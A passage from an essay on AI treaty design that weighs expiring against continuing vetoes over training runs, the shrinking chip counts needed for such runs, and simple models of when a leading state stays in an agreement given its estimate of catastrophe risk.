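The strongest reply is that the danger does not depend on the date a veto expires. If nobody knows in month four whether A can control the model, nobody may know in month seven either. Suppose each run carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and waiting does not reduce it. Ten runs then carry a combined risk of about 18 percent, whether they start on time or six months late. Scher and colleagues left an end date out of their draft because they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable and think developers are not on course to solve the problem before they build superintelligence. Kokotajlo's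 plan would also let a pause continue until the safety problem was solved.

A continuing ban has a serious weakness too, because it becomes harder to enforce as methods improve and developers need fewer chips for the same result. If the number halved every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about ten in a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the number needed shrinks. Scher and colleagues accept that technical advances could undermine their proposed agreement, and would restrict research on better methods as well as the size of training runs. That could slow the decline in the number of chips needed, but governments would have to watch researchers as well as chips, which is considerably more intrusive.

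The two positions are easier to reconcile if the treaty separates a general ceiling from one state's veto. All the parties would agree on the ceiling, which could continue by default because it would bind them equally. The veto would apply only to runs below the ceiling, which the parties had already judged tolerable in principle, so it could lapse without leaving B unprotected. This would not remove the dispute, because if raising the ceiling required everyone's consent, B could still hold A below it indefinitely, and the parties would again argue about conditions like Finke's.

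The more a leading state fears an AI catastrophe, the more restriction it would accept. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals that can keep an agreement or break it and race. They find that a perceived 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement, even if winning the race were worth 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power and the first to break the agreement had a 75 percent chance of winning.

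A rough calculation suggests how vetoes would affect A's decision to stay in the agreement. If today's balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0, then a 75 percent chance of winning makes breaking the agreement worth about 1.13, before allowing for catastrophe. A therefore stays if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 11 percent. If vetoes that lapse reduced the value of staying to 0.98, that threshold would rise to 13 percent. If vetoes that continue reduced it to 0.9, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. A government that put the risk at 15 percent would then stay only if the vetoes lapsed.
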